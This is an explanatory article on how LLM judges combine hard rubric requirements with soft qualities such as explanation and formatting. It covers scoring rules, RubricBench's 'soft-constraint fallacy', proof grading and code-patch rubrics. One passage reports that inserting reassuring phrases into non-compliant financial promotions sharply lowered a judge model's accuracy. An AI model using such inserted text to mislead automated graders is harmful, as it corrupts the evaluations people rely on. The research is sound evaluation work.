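# Why LLM judges trade hard rubric requirements against explanation quality and structure

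## Hard requirements, soft qualities and the ways to combine them

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades answers, usually ones written by other language models. Developers use LLM judges to assess what no program can check automatically, such as whether a medical explanation is safe to follow or whether a legal memo deals with the right statute. To make the grading less arbitrary, they often give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. The idea comes from educational measurement, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, adapts a classification from that field. A holistic rubric asks for one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores each dimension of quality separately, and an atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no question.

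A judge can score one answer at a time or compare two. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, scores answers singly by default. It calls the judge separately for each criterion and uses a formula to turn the replies into a score. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a rubric of two to ten yes/no items, and the judge has to pick the better answer in each pair. A judge that compares answers often combines the criteria in its own reasoning, with no written rule for how much each one counts. Zhang and colleagues found that some judges marked a required item as failed and then preferred the failing answer because it explained things better, which they named the soft-constraint fallacy. Whether this is a fallacy depends on what "required" means and on the rule for turning the criteria into a verdict.

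### What makes a requirement hard

A hard requirement is a criterion that should decide the verdict if an answer fails it, whatever else the answer does well. A soft quality is a merit, such as clarity, depth of explanation or layout, that a grader may weigh against other merits.

The legal philosopher Dworkin (1967) drew a similar distinction in *The Model of Rules*, arguing that legal rules apply all or nothing, whereas principles carry weight. Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, applies the idea to automated checks on British financial advertising. A duty to print a certain disclaimer works as a rule, since the disclaimer is either present or missing. The standard that a promotion be "fair, clear, and not misleading" is a principle, and a promotion can contain every required disclaimer and still mislead.

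The same example shows a limit of the analogy. Deciding whether a promotion misleads takes judgment, yet a regulator would be unlikely to excuse a misleading one because its layout was attractive. Whether a criterion is hard therefore depends on its role in the verdict, not on how easy it is to check. For example, "uses headings" is easy to check but usually soft.

Many rubrics record importance only in points. In *PRBench* (2025), a collection of expert rubrics for finance and law, criteria worth one to three points are "nice-to-have" details, and another band covers criteria that affect an answer's quality but are "not strictly required" for it to be acceptable. Other criteria could therefore be strictly required, but a point value alone cannot express that, because enough small criteria can add up to the same number of points as a large one.

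### Four combination rules

Suppose a user with a nut allergy asks for a cake recipe. The rubric has one hard requirement, that the recipe contain no nuts, and four soft criteria: steps in the right order, exact quantities, a reason for each step, and clear headings. Answer A contains no nuts and meets the first two soft criteria, but gives no reasons and has no headings. Answer B meets all four soft criteria but uses ground almonds.

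Let vᵢ be 1 if an answer meets criterion i and 0 if it does not, and let wᵢ be the weight of that criterion. The commonest rule is the weighted sum, which divides the weight of the criteria met by the total weight:

S = (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

This is compensatory scoring, in which strength on one criterion can make up for failure on another. A conjunction doesn't allow this, because the answer passes only if it meets every criterion. It can be written as a product, v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ, which is zero if any factor is zero. A grader can apply it to the whole rubric or only to the hard requirements, and h denotes the product over the hard requirements.

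Lexicographic order takes its name from the way dictionaries sort words, by the first letter that differs. Here it means comparing two answers on the hard requirements first and looking at the soft qualities only to break a tie. With s for the weighted sum over the soft criteria, A beats B if h is greater for A, or if h is the same for both and s is greater for A. A gate, finally, keeps the weighted sum but multiplies it by h, so that the score falls to zero when a hard requirement fails. (Published systems use several variants.)

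With equal weights, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Answer A (no nuts) | Answer B (almonds) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, S | 3/5 = 0.6 | 4/5 = 0.8 | B wins |
| Conjunction of all five criteria | fail | fail | no winner |
| Conjunction of the hard requirement only, h | pass | fail | A wins |
| Lexicographic order, h then s | h = 1, s = 0.5 | h = 0, s = 1 | A wins |
| Gate, h × S | 0.6 | 0 | A wins |

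The judge's findings about the two recipes are the same in every row. Only the rule changes, and with it the winner.

The gate and the lexicographic order agree on this pair but give different results when both recipes contain nuts. The gate gives both recipes zero, while lexicographic order still ranks them by their soft qualities. That ranking is useful if someone will fix the better recipe, but it makes very little sense if someone will eat the dish. The gate can also score a single answer, while lexicographic order is fundamentally a way to compare answers.

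### When a weight is heavy enough

Could a large weight do the work of a gate? Give the nut criterion weight w and leave the other four at 1. Answer A then collects w + 2 points and answer B collects 4, so A wins as soon as w is greater than 2. But this depends on A's two soft merits. Take a third recipe, C, which contains no nuts and meets none of the soft criteria. It collects w points against B's 4, and it beats B only if w is greater than 4. This is the worst case for any rubric with one hard requirement: an answer that meets that requirement and nothing else, against an answer that meets everything else. The hard requirement is safe from being outvoted only if

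w(hard) > the sum of all the other weights.

At exactly the sum the two answers tie, and below it some collection of soft merits will win.

Research on human decision-making has reached the same condition. Şimşek's *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* states the general result that if attributes take only the values 0 and 1, and each weight exceeds the sum of all the smaller weights after it, the weighted sum and the corresponding lexicographic rule always choose the same object. The weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 meet this condition. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) states the equivalence as a theorem about Take The Best, a heuristic that decides on the most reliable cue that separates two options and ignores the rest.

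Weights on ordinary rubrics fall far short of this. Rao and Callison-Burch tested their framework on ResearcherBench, a set of research questions with an average of 14.3 criteria each. The criteria carry weights from 1 for a nice-to-have to 3 for a core finding. On a question with an average number of criteria, a core finding would have to outweigh about thirteen others worth at least one point each, but four nice-to-haves are enough to outweigh it. The designers of such a scale may want that, but the scale can't be relied on to protect a hard requirement.

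Penalties follow the same arithmetic. Autorubric's formula allows negative weights for faults, divides the weighted sum by the total positive weight, and sets any negative result to zero. If the penalty for nuts is at least as large as all the positive points together, an almond cake scores zero regardless of its other merits, so the penalty works as a gate. If the penalty is smaller, points for good headings can help offset it.

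Most comparisons come out the same whether or not hard requirements can be traded against soft qualities. Şimşek fitted weighted sums to 51 datasets from fields as varied as medicine and sport. In the versions with yes/no attributes, only 17 percent of the fitted rules, on average, had weights that satisfied the condition above. Even so, in the median dataset, choosing by the first attribute that differed between two objects gave the same result as the full sum in 96 percent of pairs. Because good qualities tend to occur together, a judge that treats hard requirements as tradeable can look sound on ordinary pairs. Only pairs in which the hard requirement and the soft qualities favor different answers will expose the problem.

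### What strict rules cost

Testing specialists have long faced the same choice, and they don't think strict rules are always better. In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Zieky and Perie describe a student who needs 26 points in geometry and 30 in algebra but gets 20 and 36. The student's total of 56 equals the sum of the two pass marks, so the student passes under compensatory scoring and fails under conjunctive scoring. Zieky and Perie consider compensation sensible in many academic subjects, since people are not equally good at everything. They reject it for a test of English as a foreign language because reading English very well does not make up for being unable to speak it.

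The choice also depends on how serious a wrong pass would be. Ogilvie's *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing* (1978) reports the psychologist Hillel Einhorn's finding that a conjunctive strategy, which sets a separate cut-off for each attribute, suits decisions in which wrongly accepting something has serious consequences. The nut allergy is such a case, and so is Zieky and Perie's example of licensing airline pilots.

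But conjunctive scoring also makes decisions less reliable because, as Zieky and Perie point out, the least reliable score controls whether the student passes. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) measured the effect at Heidelberg's medical school, where 147 students had to pass two written exams and a practical one separately. Each exam had a reliability above 0.75. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the joint decision's agreement with the students' true standing was only 0.49, and its estimated agreement with an equivalent set of exams was 0.47. Low failure rates explain part of this (only seven students failed anything), so the figures don't apply directly to LLM judges, whose test sets often contain plenty of failures. But an LLM judge's errors also accumulate across requirements. If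 it reads each of five hard requirements correctly 95 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will pass a faultless answer only about 77 percent of the time.

Economists also object that lexicographic rules seem unreasonably rigid, because a tiny difference on the top attribute overrides large differences on everything else (*A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, 2021). A yes/no criterion has no degrees, but a tiny difference can still decide which side of the threshold an answer falls on. If a hard requirement caps an answer at 200 words, an answer of 201 words fails just as completely as one of 900. Anyone who sets a hard requirement should either accept this or choose a more lenient threshold.

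### Three ways to end up with the almond cake

Suppose a judge reads both recipes and prefers answer B. At least three different errors could lead to that verdict, and each needs a different fix.

The judge may have missed the violation. It overlooks the almonds in the ingredient list, or fails to count them as nuts, and marks the requirement as met. No combination rule can fix this, because every rule takes the judge's findings as its input. Given the wrong finding, the gate gives answer B a perfect score. The judge needs to read better. Sarkar's experiments contain such errors. One large judge model assessed promotions against the UK's Consumer Duty, under which firms must deliver good outcomes for retail customers, with an accuracy of 0.74. Sarkar then had short assurances such as "Client can absorb a total loss" inserted into promotions that broke the duty. On these the judge's accuracy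 fell to 0.27, because it took the assurances as evidence of compliance. The drop is large, though the set had only 28 altered texts across two regulatory principles.

The judge may instead have identified the violation but let other merits outweigh it. For example, it writes that answer B contains nuts and then recommends answer B for its clear reasoning. This is the soft-constraint fallacy in the strict sense. The error lies in how the judge combined a correct finding with the answer's other merits, so a gate computed from the judge's own findings would have reversed the verdict. For similar reasons, some proposals for exam grading don't let the judge combine the findings. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) recommends that examiners define "cardinal errors" in advance, decide themselves how points convert to grades, and let code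 apply the conversion.

The remaining possibility is that the rubric never settled the matter. Without the label "hard requirement", it is a list of five yes/no items with no weights or order of priority. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose that a rubric supports a verdict only if every weighting it permits favours the same answer. Both recipes have ordered steps and exact quantities, so those items cancel, and A's lead over B is the weight of the nut criterion minus the combined weight of reasons and headings. That number is positive under some weightings and negative under others, so the unlabelled rubric picks no winner by this test. Pan and colleagues treat equal weights as an extra premise, which favours whichever answer meets more criteria. A judge that prefers A has also added a premise, though a more sensible one for someone with an allergy. The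 fault they identify is giving a firm verdict without stating the premise, which can be fixed by changing the rubric or the way the judge reports its decision.

A vague criterion is a different problem from any of these. *RubricCraft* (2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet task in which no other sheet may change, and an attempt that restyles a header on another sheet. It is unclear whether restyling counts as a change, so two careful judges can disagree about whether the attempt meets the requirement, even before they weigh it against other qualities.

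It can be hard to tell whether a judge let other qualities outweigh a requirement or the rubric failed to make clear that the requirement was binding. Zhang and colleagues define a rubric as a set of essential conditions, which seems to make every item hard. They also suggest that future rubrics distinguish hard from soft constraints or assign explicit weights, which implies that a plain checklist may leave the priority unclear. Sometimes the task makes the priority clear, as when a user mentions a nut allergy. To diagnose a bad verdict, an investigator needs the judge's finding on the disputed item, its final choice, and a clear statement in the rubric or the task that the item was binding.

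## What RubricBench found when judges applied correct rubrics

Zhang and colleagues built RubricBench mainly to test whether language models can write good rubrics, and they found that judges do far better with human-written ones. The soft-constraint fallacy comes from a shorter part of the paper on the execution gap, the errors that remain when judges have these correct rubrics but apply them wrongly. The conference version, published in July 2026, has Junyi Zhou as first author, so later papers cite the benchmark under either name.

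### Choosing the pairs and writing the rubrics

The 1,147 pairs come from existing preference datasets, including HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench2. Chat accounts for 36.5 percent of them, coding for 23.9 percent, and science and mathematics for 23.8 percent. The rest cover instruction following and safety. Most pairs in those datasets are easy, so Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs with at least one of three features.

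One feature is a complicated instruction with several stated or implied demands. For example, someone who asks for an explanation of blockchain for their grandparents implies that the answer should avoid jargon. Another is a worse answer that looks better because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has better formatting, or sounds more confident or professional. The last is flawed reasoning by judge models. Zhang and colleagues had several judge models write out evaluations and kept pairs where these showed at least two kinds of reasoning error, which could be invented steps, contradictions, or omitted constraints from the instruction.

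This makes RubricBench good at exposing conflicts between requirements and presentation, which are rare in ordinary pairs, but its error rates are a poor guide to those in everyday grading. If the errors used by the reasoning filter were the judges' own, as the description suggests, some pairs are in the benchmark because judges had already failed to enforce a constraint on them. That makes it less surprising that judges fail to enforce constraints on the benchmark.

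Most of the human rubrics have four to six items. Annotators saw only the instruction when writing them, so that they could not tailor the rubric to a favorite answer. They included both stated requirements and implied ones, such as rest breaks and accessible routes in a walking tour for elderly people. Two annotators worked on each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer merged their versions, keeping only items they agreed on and removing anything subjective, ambiguous or non-essential. A final check looked for contradictions and overlaps.

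RubricBench counts a verdict as correct if it matches the human preference between the two answers. Zhang and colleagues added rubrics to pairs that already had a preferred answer, so the preference doesn't necessarily follow from the rubric. A judge could apply every rubric item correctly and still have its verdict counted as wrong if the people who chose the preferred answer cared about something the rubric leaves out.

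### Accuracy with and without human rubrics

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models as judges under three conditions. In the first, the judge saw only the instruction and the two answers. In the second, it wrote its own rubric from the instruction and applied it. In the third, it applied the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, with the remaining errors in the last column.

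| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Errors with human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 17.1 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.6 |

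Without a rubric, two of the judges score below 50 percent, which is worse than random guessing. We would expect this if the filters selected pairs in which the worse answer looks better.

Gemini-3-Flash gains only 1.6 points from writing its own rubric, and another 27.3 from using the human rubric instead. One of the paper's examples shows why. A user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic instead, so the judge rejects the answer that asks for the rate and accepts one that assumes 3 percent. Such misses are common. Rubrics from OpenRubric, the pipeline behind the paper's best results, recovered 47.5 percent of the human items, and 72.6 percent of their own items matched no human item. Model-written rubrics also contain more items that are rigid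 without being necessary. By contrast, two randomly chosen items from the human rubric were enough to bring Gemini-3-Flash to 75.4 percent.

The errors in the last column are the ones relevant to the soft-constraint fallacy. Gemini-3-Flash makes them on about 169 pairs. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge, makes many more. The other six judges differ only slightly, and their order doesn't follow the usual ranking of the models. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, does slightly worse than the cheaper Gemini-3-Flash. The newest of these models date from early 2026, so current judges may do better.

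Two other groups have since repeated the human-rubric condition with GPT-OSS-120B. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.1 percent, and *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.35 percent, averaged over six runs using the OpenRubric method. Both figures are slightly below the original 84.7 percent, but close enough to it that the plateau in the mid-eighties is unlikely to be an accident of one set of runs.

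Zhang and colleagues attribute the plateau to partly ambiguous human preferences in open-ended tasks and to judges' execution errors. Only the execution errors are failures of the judge. Separating the two causes requires knowing how well people do with the same rubrics.

### How much better were people?

Zhang and colleagues gave 100 randomly chosen pairs to two people experienced in evaluating language models. With the human rubrics, the people chose the preferred answer 92 percent of the time, and a Gemini model did so 83 percent of the time on the same pairs. With rubrics written by Gemini, the people fell to 61 percent and Gemini to 54. Accuracy fell by about 30 points for both, which supports the paper's main claim that the rubric matters more than who applies it.

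The nine-point difference with human rubrics is weaker evidence. On 100 pairs it amounts to nine pairs. If the two results came from separate random samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 100 + 0.83 × 0.17 / 100) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 points. A 95 percent confidence interval would then run from roughly 0 to 18 points, and would just include no difference at all.

But the people and Gemini judged the same pairs, so the right calculation depends on how often they got the same pairs wrong. The people got 8 pairs wrong and Gemini got 17 wrong. If Gemini also got all 8 of the pairs that the people missed wrong, the two differ on only 9 pairs, and the people are right on all 9. A split that uneven would occur about 4 times in 1,000 if the people and Gemini were equally accurate. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 15 points. If they never got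 the same pair wrong, they differ on 25 pairs, with the people right on 17 and Gemini right on 8. A split at least that uneven would occur about 11 percent of the time by chance, and the interval runs from about −1 to 19 points.

The paper doesn't report how many errors Gemini and the people shared. The difference passes the usual 5 percent significance threshold only if Gemini also failed on at least four of the eight pairs the people got wrong. That is quite plausible, since an ambiguous pair or a wrong label would mislead both. So people probably do apply these rubrics better than Gemini did, but the advantage could be anything from very small to nearly 20 points. The calculation also treats 92 percent as a single set of answers, although it summarizes the work of two people, and two people give little idea of how much human judges vary. Gemini-3-Flash scored 85.3 percent on the full benchmark,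 which would narrow the gap to under seven points if it was the model in this study.

If we take the figures at face value, about half of Gemini's 17 errors appear to have been on pairs that people can judge correctly with the same rubric. Changing the judge may not fix the other half.

### The instructions that the judge received

OpenRubric's judging prompt, which Zhang and colleagues print in an appendix, is important for interpreting the errors. The judge receives the user's instruction, the rubric as a checklist, and the two answers. Its instructions are to act as a strict evaluator, judge only by the checklist, and ignore length and formatting unless an item mentions them.

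The judge then marks each answer "Meets" or "Fails" on every checklist item, with a short reason. Next, it explains its choice of winner based on the checklist. Finally, it outputs A or B for whichever answer "performed better on the checklist".

The prompt doesn't define "performed better" or state that any rubric item is binding. It gives no weights and no rule for cases where each answer fails a different item, both answers meet every item, or both fail something essential. The judge can't declare a tie or reject both answers, because the format allows only A or B as a verdict.

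The prompt's only hint is its example of a good explanation, in which A is the "clear winner" because B failed an "Essential Criterion" and A met all of them. A judge could infer that failing an essential item decides the comparison, but this helps most when the checklist marks some items as essential. When OpenRubric has a model write the rubric, it asks for items sorted by importance, starting with "non-negotiable" hard constraints and ending with optional points of style and a list of pitfalls. The protocol for the human rubrics has no such levels, so although judges given a human rubric got much better criteria, they apparently weren't told which ones were hard.

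Zhang and colleagues may have thought such labels unnecessary because they meant every item to be essential. But the prompt doesn't tell the judge this. Someone asked which answer did better on a plain checklist could reasonably count the items each one met, which is compensatory scoring with equal weights. This makes it harder to call every such verdict a failure to follow the rubric. Pan and colleagues study this kind of omission under controlled conditions.

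### Four ways to misapply a rubric

Zhang and colleagues sort the execution errors into four groups and illustrate each with one case. They don't name the judge model or the prompt behind each case, but the only rubric-based judging prompt they print is OpenRubric's.

The soft-constraint fallacy appears in a coding task about spacing planets in 3D space. The rubric requires a "complete, directly usable replacement snippet" for a function called generateRandomPlanets. Answer A supplies the whole function, while Answer B supplies a patch for a smaller piece of code that checks whether two planets are too close, and a separate grid-based alternative. The judge noted that B "fails complete, directly reusable version" but chose B for "better diagnosis/explanation".

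The judge read the answers correctly, and a gate on the completeness item would have made A the winner if A also passed any other hard requirements. This is the clearest case of the four, but the paper quotes only the disputed item, so it is unclear whether the rubric also had an item about explanation. If it did, the judge weighed two listed criteria against each other without knowing their relative importance. If it didn't, the judge made the clearly worse mistake of crediting a merit from outside the rubric, which the OpenRubric prompt expressly forbids.

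Zhang and colleagues call the next failure implicit re-weighting. The task concerns a quarterback who throws pick-sixes (interceptions returned for touchdowns) against UTEP, a college team winless in seven games. The answer must be a screenplay and name a real quarterback from the NFL, the American professional league. Answer A is a screenplay about a fictional quarterback. Answer B uses a real quarterback's name but places him in college football, and it isn't a screenplay. The judge wrote that both answers failed the NFL requirement, then counted items, found that A met four out of five, and chose A.

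Counting items gives the screenplay format the same weight as the use of a real quarterback's name. Zhang and colleagues criticize judges for departing from the priorities people intended, but their rubrics have no place to record priorities. Whether B failed the NFL item is also debatable, since the name it uses is real. If B passed, each answer fails one of the two required items, and the rubric doesn't rank the failures. A gate wouldn't help on either reading, because both answers would score zero. To choose B, the judge would need some indication that the real name matters more than the format.

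Weighting criteria equally can make a judge less accurate even when the criteria are good. Sun and colleagues used preference data to learn about 1,000 reusable criteria and their weights, then had GPT-OSS-120B apply six criteria to each RubricBench pair. With the same selection method, accuracy was 82.8 percent using the learned weights and 64.3 percent using equal weights. Human rubrics would probably lose less accuracy, because people wrote each item for the specific instruction, whereas some of the six learned criteria may hardly bear on it.

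In the third group, missing decision semantics, the rubric doesn't contain enough to produce a verdict. In one example, two answers give advice on hydration, and both meet every rubric item. The judge had to pick one, and it called B "marginally superior" because it fitted better with healthy drinking habits, which the rubric doesn't mention. The judge didn't trade away a hard requirement, because neither answer failed one. It did go outside the rubric, but the rubric gave it no reason to prefer either answer, so the right verdict would have been a tie.

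Chen and colleagues also ran two methods, TICK and CheckEval, that turn a rubric into yes/no questions and allow a tie when two responses score equally. With RubricBench's human rubrics, each method tied on about 20 percent of the pairs. Both were right on about 88 percent of the pairs they decided, compared with 83.35 percent for OpenRubric, which always picked a winner.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the OpenRubric judge's accuracy on the pairs that TICK left undecided. If the judge was also right on 88 percent of the 78 percent of pairs that TICK decided, it must have been right on only about 65 percent of the rest to reach 83.35 percent overall. The undecided pairs would then account for a little under half of its errors. The estimate is crude because the pairs that are difficult for one method may not be difficult for the other. A priority rule could also settle some ties in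 the count, such as when one answer fails a hard requirement and the other fails a minor one. Even so, much of the execution gap may come from pairs for which the rubric, as written, doesn't determine a winner.

In the last group, resistance to rejection, a judge picks a winner although neither answer is acceptable. In one example, a user asks for Java code that converts SQL queries to queries for the database MongoDB and wants it to "handle all the cases". No short program can do that. According to Zhang and colleagues, the rubric implies that an answer should deliver a working converter for a limited subset, and that the judge should otherwise reject it or abstain. Answer A attempts the conversion, but the code doesn't compile and misuses the programming interface. Answer B compiles but has only comments where the conversion should be. The judge called compiling "central" and chose B.

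The judge let one item outweigh all the others, which is almost the reverse of the soft-constraint fallacy, where a hard requirement is treated as soft. It chose the item poorly, since a converter that doesn't convert anything is of little use. But if it was working under the OpenRubric prompt, it could not have rejected both answers, and a gate would again have given both zero. The paper faults the judge for not abstaining, but the documented output format has no option to abstain.

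### How much of the gap is trading?

Of the four cases, only the planet case clearly shows a judge trading away a hard requirement, and it is the only one where a gate would have changed the verdict. Zhang and colleagues write that judges "often" identify the relevant item and then fail to enforce it, but they give no count for any of the four groups. The four cases can't be used to estimate the share of Gemini-3-Flash's 169 errors that involve trading either, because they are illustrations and not a sample.

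Sun and colleagues come closer to a count, although they sorted errors for a different purpose. GPT-OSS-120B got 194 of the 1,147 pairs wrong with the human rubrics. With the learned criteria, it got 152 of those 194 right but made 155 new errors on other pairs. Its success on most of the 194 pairs with different criteria suggests that the human rubric was sometimes part of the problem.

RubricBench's examples support this. For a light novel, the judge decided based on whether the story named a particular breakfast item, at the expense of storytelling quality. In another pair, a user wanted a polite email explaining that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The human rubric rewarded completeness, so the judge preferred a long reply with topics the user hadn't asked for over a single paragraph that met the request. In both examples, the judge followed a rubric that stressed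 the wrong things, so the benchmark's "correct" rubrics are only approximately correct.

That leaves 42 pairs that the judge got wrong with both sets of criteria. Sun and colleagues attribute 18 to subjective taste, with no checkable criterion. In another 19, the judge could not apply the criteria reliably, for instance when an answer had to start with a verb or a chemistry calculation contained hidden errors. They attribute the other 5 to probable mistakes in the labels. Trading is not among these categories, but Sun and colleagues were not looking for it, and a judge that excused a missed requirement might well have been counted in one of them.

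In two of the examples from Sun and colleagues, the judge's verdict contradicts its own rulings on the rubric items. In one, which compares a pair of Python programs, the judge rated the answers equal on the first six items and slightly favored answer A on the seventh, but chose B. In the other, a mathematics problem, its item-by-item reasoning favored B, but it chose A. Sun and colleagues list the mathematics problem under probable label mistakes. However, the verdict for A was counted as wrong, so the label must have been B, which matches the judge's reasoning on the items. This looks more like an error in combining the rulings than a bad label. In both examples the judge failed to combine its rulings correctly, but neither is a clear case of the soft-constraint fallacy, because neither description mentions a hard requirement or a more attractive explanation.

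Existing transcripts made with the OpenRubric prompt would be enough for a proper count, because they contain the judge's ruling on every item. Anyone who has them could mark the binding items, count the wrong verdicts in which the judge failed the answer it chose on a binding item but passed the other answer on all of them, and compare that count with the total.

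## The same failure in other evaluation tasks

Most studies of LLM judges don't record whether the judge noticed a failed requirement before giving its verdict. They only compare the final score with a human grade or a test result, which can show that judges accepted bad answers but not why. The most direct case outside RubricBench comes from proof grading, where the judge named the fatal fault before giving credit for the rest of the proof.

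### Mathematical proofs

One invalid step can leave a theorem unproved, however clear the rest of the argument is. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), seven LLM judges graded proofs that five models had written for 272 university-level problems. Experts graded the same proofs from 0 to 1. A score of 0.9 or more is a pass and means the proof is logically complete, with only minor gaps in the exposition.

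In one case, GPT-5.2 Pro identified a fatal flaw in a proof but awarded it 0.5 as partial credit for the rest. That is well below the pass mark, so the flaw still made the proof fail. The scale also allows partial credit for broken proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues describe typical proofs at 0.75 as structurally sound but with "subtle, fatal logical gaps". Whether the 0.5 is a mistake therefore depends on how someone uses the score. It does no harm if the score only determines whether the proof passes, but if the scores are averaged, two proofs like this one count as much as one correct proof.

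The judges also passed many proofs that the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro passed the smallest share of these proofs, 38.0 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8 percent. The experts failed about a third of all the proofs, so GPT-5.2 Pro wrongly passed roughly 12 percent of the total. These rates don't show whether a judge missed the flaws or detected them and passed the proof anyway.

Gonzalez and colleagues also asked the judges for a strict pass or fail instead of a graded score, and they were still lenient in the same way. If the judges had mainly been noticing fatal flaws and giving partial credit anyway, removing partial credit should have made them stricter. So missed flaws are probably the larger problem, although a judge could also notice a flaw but excuse it in its reasoning before it writes "pass".

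Presentation seems to affect some judges' grades. Grades from Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick correlated only weakly (about 0.17 and 0.16) with how densely a proof used LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics. GPT-5.2 Pro's grades showed no such correlation, so dense formatting is unlikely to explain why it passed proofs it should have failed.

Gonzalez and colleagues also tried a stricter rubric, which penalized proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them. Scores hardly changed, with the average for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs, for example, falling from 0.957 to 0.926. They conclude that judges fail to enforce such restrictions even when told to. This is weak evidence of trading, because a small drop in the average is hard to interpret without knowing how many proofs broke the restriction. GPT-5.2 Pro's agreement with the experts also stayed about the same under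 the stricter rubric, but the experts had graded with the more permissive rubric, so their grades can't show whether the judge applied the stricter one correctly.

Other proof-grading studies also suggest that graders miss errors more often than they notice and excuse them. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) compared a grader that had a reference solution and marking scheme with one that had neither. On weak proofs, which scored 0 to 2 out of 7, the grader without this material gave 1.7 points too many on average. They inspected the 20 proofs on which the scores differed most, all by at least 4 points. In 80 percent of them, a sophisticated presentation hid a fundamental logical error. A reference solution helps a grader find errors but gives it no new reason to penalize them, so the grader without one had probably missed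 the error.

*RefGrader* (Mahdavi et al., 2025) asked models to find all the errors in a competition proof before grading it from 0 to 7. The models separated correct proofs from incorrect ones well, and most of their wrong grades were off by one step on that scale. This suggests that judges' grades usually reflect the errors they have written down, at least when deciding whether a proof is correct. The test provides less evidence about partial credit, because few of the proofs deserved a grade between 2 and 6.

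Sometimes the grading instructions themselves let a judge offset a fatal error with points earned elsewhere. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small model to prove theorems, prompts its judge to award points for each step of a marking scheme and add them up. Under the same prompt, major mistakes "usually cost a significant number of points, potentially invalidating the proof". A judge that gives a broken proof half marks is arguably following these instructions, because "usually" and "potentially" let it decide how much a fatal mistake matters.

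Stricter deductions can also produce unfair scores. Ma and colleagues found that their grader sometimes punished one error twice, first by withholding points for several steps and then by deducting more for a "major error". A solution that had made substantial progress could score 0 out of 7.

### Code patches

For code, the hard requirement is usually that the program works. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge could assess code without running it. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. A patch, or proposed code change, succeeds only if it passes all the tests designated for its issue. An AI agent read each project's code and wrote a rubric, weighting each criterion from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (must have). The judge saw the issue, the patch and the criteria,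 but not the weights, and marked each criterion as met or unmet. The score was the weighted share of criteria met.

Of 3,606 patches that failed the tests, 645 (17.9 percent) scored at least 0.836, the average score for successful patches. One patch for the astronomy library Astropy scored 0.943 even though it contained a malformed line that caused an error as soon as the code was imported. The judge missed the defect, which was visible in the text of the patch.

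The formula could have produced a similar score even if the judge had noticed a serious failure, because adding up the judge's grades lets other criteria offset a failed must-have. The median rubric has ten criteria. If their weights average 2, they add up to 20 points, and a patch that fails one must-have but meets everything else scores 17/20, or 0.85, which is still higher than the average score of a successful patch.

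Gerek and colleagues define the score as the share of requirements met, not the probability that a patch works, so this isn't necessarily a flaw in the score. It becomes a flaw if a developer uses the score alone to decide which patches to accept.

Not all 645 patches are bad, either. In one task from the web framework Django, nine patches scored 1.0 but failed because the tests required the exact output "0-0-0", which was not in the issue. Gerek and colleagues don't estimate how many of the high-scoring failures come from unfair tests, missed defects or poor criteria, so 17.9 percent is not the judge's error rate.

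### Instructions with exact constraints

RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges and reward models, has a section of 112 prompts that each include a constraint a program can check, such as that a certain word must appear in the fifteenth sentence. Each prompt comes with four answers, only one of which passes the benchmark's checks.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) tested 114 models on this and other benchmarks, using a statistical method from educational testing to flag items on which stronger models were less likely to choose the labeled answer. It flagged 21 percent of the items with exact constraints, compared with about 5 percent of items overall. A flag can mean that the label is wrong or that strong models share a mistake.

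Land and Bikel inspected the most suspicious constraint items by hand and found that the main problem was the labels. Often the labeled answer satisfied the constraint only mechanically or in part, while a rejected answer worked it in more naturally. They also found items where the labeled answer met the constraint best but "a fluent rejected with weaker compliance wins the model vote". This resembles the soft-constraint fallacy, with fluency outweighing an exact requirement. They don't say how often these cases occurred or whether the models had detected the weaker compliance.

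Both printed examples from this section are mislabeled. One prompt asks for at least ten palindromes of five or more letters. The answer labeled as better has seven valid ones and the answer the models chose has eight, so a judge that prefers the second isn't trading compliance for a better explanation.

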